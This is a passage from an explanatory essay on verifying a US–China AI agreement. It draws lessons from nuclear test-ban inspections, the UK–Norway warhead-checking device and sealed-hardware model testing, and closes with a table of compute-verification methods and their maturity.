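Even if all the technical problems were solved, the two governments might still refuse, because monitoring that exposes cheating can also expose secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main reason countries so seldom limit their arms. Often, any monitoring close enough to prove compliance would also make the monitored country easier to attack. They find the problem in interwar rivalries, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991, when Saddam Hussein had good reason to think that full openness would leave him vulnerable to his enemies.

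The talks on banning nuclear tests illustrate this. By the early 1960s each superpower could detect the other's tests in the air, under water or in space from far away. Underground tests were harder to identify because a small one looked much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. It had once asked for 20 visits a year, but by early 1963 it had reduced its request to seven. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three. He thought an American negotiator had hinted that this would be enough, which the negotiator denied, and he regarded even three as a concession to people who wanted to spy.

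Suppose there were 70 suspicious tremors a year, four of them secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Seven visits would catch at least one test 35 per cent of the time, and three visits 16 per cent. Good seismologists would have improved the odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors. The quarrel over the number of visits was at least as much about what American senators and the Soviet armed forces would accept as about detecting tests.

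In August 1963 the two governments and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and so needed no inspectors. It reduced fallout, but the superpowers went on to conduct hundreds of tests underground. An AI agreement that covered only what satellites can see might similarly lead developers to move their work to smaller sites.

AI inspectors could accidentally learn sensitive information. Records of a training run would reveal methods that took years to develop, and a data centre may hold customers' private information or military work. An attacker could also use a list of declared sites to choose targets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to threaten one another's data centres, and Iran's declared enrichment plants were under IAEA safeguards when Israel and the United States bombed them.

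### Answers without secrets

Nuclear scientists have looked for ways to give an inspector a yes or no answer and no other information. From 2007 Britain and Norway worked on a device for checking that a sealed container held a nuclear warhead. It measured the radiation inside but displayed only a green or red light. The teams practised with a harmless radioactive source in place of a warhead. Besides building the device, they had to assure the host that it leaked nothing and the inspector that the host had not rigged it.

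The AI equivalent is a sealed computer that checks a model or a training record and reports only whether it passed. Some of the parts exist. Nvidia's recent chips can keep data encrypted while they work on it and can prove which software they are running. The non-profit OpenMined ran a small pilot with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which an evaluator tested a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions.

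Those features protect a company's data from its cloud provider. Under a treaty, they would have to withstand a government that has the chips in its own building, years to work on them and excellent engineers. China would also have to trust American chips to report accurately on Chinese data centres, and its regulators already suspect that Nvidia's chips contain hidden switches.

| Method | How far it has got |
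|---|---|
| Estimating the size of large data centres from satellite pictures and permits | In regular use by researchers |
| Developers' reports of large training runs | Required in the European Union since August 2025, above 10^25 operations |
| Recognising training from power use and network traffic | Laboratory experiments, mostly with nobody trying to disguise the work |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Experiments on small models; researchers have found ways to fool some versions |
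| Testing a model inside sealed hardware | Small pilots |
| An international chip register with random checks | Proposal |
| Devices attached to chips that report on their work to a rival | Proposal, with early research |
| Inspecting a rival's AI data centre | Never tried |

Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025 and were cautiously hopeful. They described six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, using security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. But they found that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not faced a serious attack, and that getting them ready would take substantial research.

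The United States and China could begin that research before they agree on any limits. American and Soviet scientists did so in 1988, when each team took its instruments to the other country's test site and measured a nuclear explosion. The visits helped settle an argument about how accurately outsiders could judge the size of a test, and two years later the two countries ratified a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests, which then took effect. A similar experiment for AI would need a few hundred chips and an old model whose details are no longer sensitive. One laboratory could try to hide a training run while the other tried to find it, and then they could switch roles.
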